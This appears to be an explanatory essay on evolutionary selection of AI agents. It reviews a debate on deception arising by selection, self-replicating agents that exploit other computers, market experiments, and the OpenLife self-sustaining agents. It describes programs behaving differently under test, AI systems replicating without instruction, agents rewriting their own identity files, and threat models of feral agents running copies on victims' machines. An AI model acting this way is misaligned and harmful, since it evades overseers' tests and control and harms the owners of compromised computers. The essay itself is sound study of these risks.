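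A second disagreement is about whether selection can produce deception. Boudry and Friederich argue that the case for selection producing selfishness is circular, because an AI system would hide its selfishness from human selectors only if it were already selfish. They also expect developers to notice and select against such traits before they build up. But in Ofria's Avida experiment, programs copied themselves and a human-designed test removed some of them, so people controlled only part of the selection. The programs evolved to behave differently during the test, without having any intentions, because those that did so escaped removal. Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception without intent, but sees no sign that this has happened in current language models, whose developers retrain them when they appear deceptive.

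In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong. As AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing the failure.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders always worked this way, selecting dogs for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true, but software can spread much faster than a breed of dog. If a million copies of the system in the example each performed one task, about ten would fail.

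The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not arise through evolution, but say they make a transition to an ecosystem possible. They call for immediate regulation on precautionary grounds. Boudry objects that precaution can delay useful technology, but endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks some agents will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, while Müller and colleagues fear that AI could come to dominate or replace humans.

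### Whether a market is a breeder

Developers don't fully control which AI systems spread, because customers, competitors and hobbyists also choose what to use and copy. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if a company selects for obedience, online platforms may later select for engagement, and competition may favour releasing a product quickly over making it safe.

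Boudry regards this as breeding by many people at once, much as medieval farmers bred crops through thousands of separate and often unconscious decisions. Different breeders want different things, so their choices may be less likely to converge on one dangerous type. An AI system bred to be addictive could still do harm, but Boudry would attribute that harm to people seeking profit.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a market can produce results none of its participants intended. The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how this can happen. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrote the agents' prompts under the same instruction in every condition. Neither the model nor the agents had access to the payment rules.

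Agents received 100 units for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer, so they needed to get 80% right to break even. The other charged one unit per token written, so they broke even at 100 tokens per answer. In the first round, the average agent would have lost a little over 200 units in either market. At that rate, an agent with a starting balance of 1,000 units would survive only about five rounds.

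| | First round | Last round, wrong answers fined | Last round, tokens charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37% | 94% | 10% |
| Tokens per answer | About 310 | 443 | 160 |

The same source of edits therefore produced nearly opposite populations. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens written was 0.82, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. The evolved prompts help explain the drop in accuracy. Examples from the token market instruct agents to be silent, work fast and write no reasoning, which suggests the agents were still trying to answer but no longer had the means to do it well.

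Under Boudry and Friederich's definition, these agents were domesticated, because the researchers' software controlled all the copying. Yet no one selected for wrong answers. People who control reproduction don't necessarily control which traits evolve, especially if they measure only some of them. In a real market, customers who checked the answers would probably stop paying, which would restore selection for accuracy, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that customers often can't or don't check.

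The two sides could therefore agree on what happens in a market and still disagree about what to call it. The label is less useful for predicting which traits will spread than knowing which traits affect copying, whether anyone measures them, and whether anyone can change the rules in time.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make a similar point about regulation. They consider the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to enforce without measurable limits. They propose checking a system for five properties:

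- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It has a way to vary them, such as rewriting or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, a market or the need to evade removal.
- It has access to outside resources, such as web browsers or cloud computers.

They also want developers to keep records of each system's lineage, and to prevent systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

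### Agents that had to earn their keep

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an ecosystem than most experiments with language models, because its agents had to support themselves in the real economy. By mid-June 2026, its six agents had been running for about twelve weeks, and the experiment was still under way. The agents had internet access, long-term memories and a way to take payments, but no assigned task. Every call to a language model came out of an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out of money would stop.

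None of the agents earned enough to continue. The starting balance was $600, and from 9 May the researchers provided an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came in the 13th week, when a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays by an agent called sami.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the low earnings. The agents were poor at finding and pursuing their own ways to make money, even though their language models could solve problems that people gave them. Online services also shut out autonomous software, for example with phone verification and tests designed to exclude bots.

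The agents did change themselves by rewriting the files that described their identity and policies, which they reread each time they woke. For instance, sami used up most of its daily budget by waking every five minutes at night. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami rewrote its identity file around a message to "the next self who wakes up". Agents also learned from mistakes. After one ran a command using an access key from an unsolicited email without checking the sender, the agents began to record how much they trusted each contact.

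The researchers influenced these changes too. The original software included an instruction to agents not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. In late April, the researchers removed this instruction and told the agents they were artificial life. Spontaneous activity then rose steeply, but the researchers made other changes during the run, so they can't separate the effects. They saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, although they controlled the agents' budgets and could stop any agent.

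OpenLife therefore had variation, memory and scarce resources, but Masumori and colleagues describe no reproduction, and no selection among the agents:

| System | What made the copies | What determined which programs left more copies | What offspring inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | The programs | Success in copying themselves and avoiding removal | Code with random errors |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The search system | Benchmark scores and number of working children | Code edited by the parent |
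| Pilgrim's token market | The simulator | Profit under the researchers' rules | A rewritten prompt |
| OpenLife | Nothing | Nothing, since no agent reproduced | Nothing, though each agent kept its own notes |

The notes carried information between an agent's sessions, and agents shared warnings with each other. This is learning and cultural transmission, not inheritance by offspring. The agents grew more distinct in what they wrote on their own, but a population can diversify this way without any of its members reproducing.

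Without the allowance, all six agents would probably have stopped. An environment where no program can earn enough to cover its costs eliminates the whole population before selection can improve it. To sustain a lineage by earning money, each agent would have to cover its own costs and those of making and running at least one successor. Copying files costs very little, but running the copy costs more, and training a new model, as Hintze's replicators did, costs more still.

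An agent could also obtain computing power without earning money. If it broke into other people's computers, as agents did in the experiments that Müller and colleagues cite, it could run copies of itself at its victims' expense. OpenLife's poor sales are therefore weak evidence about whether such an agent could persist. Its survival would depend on how quickly it made copies compared with how quickly people found and removed them.
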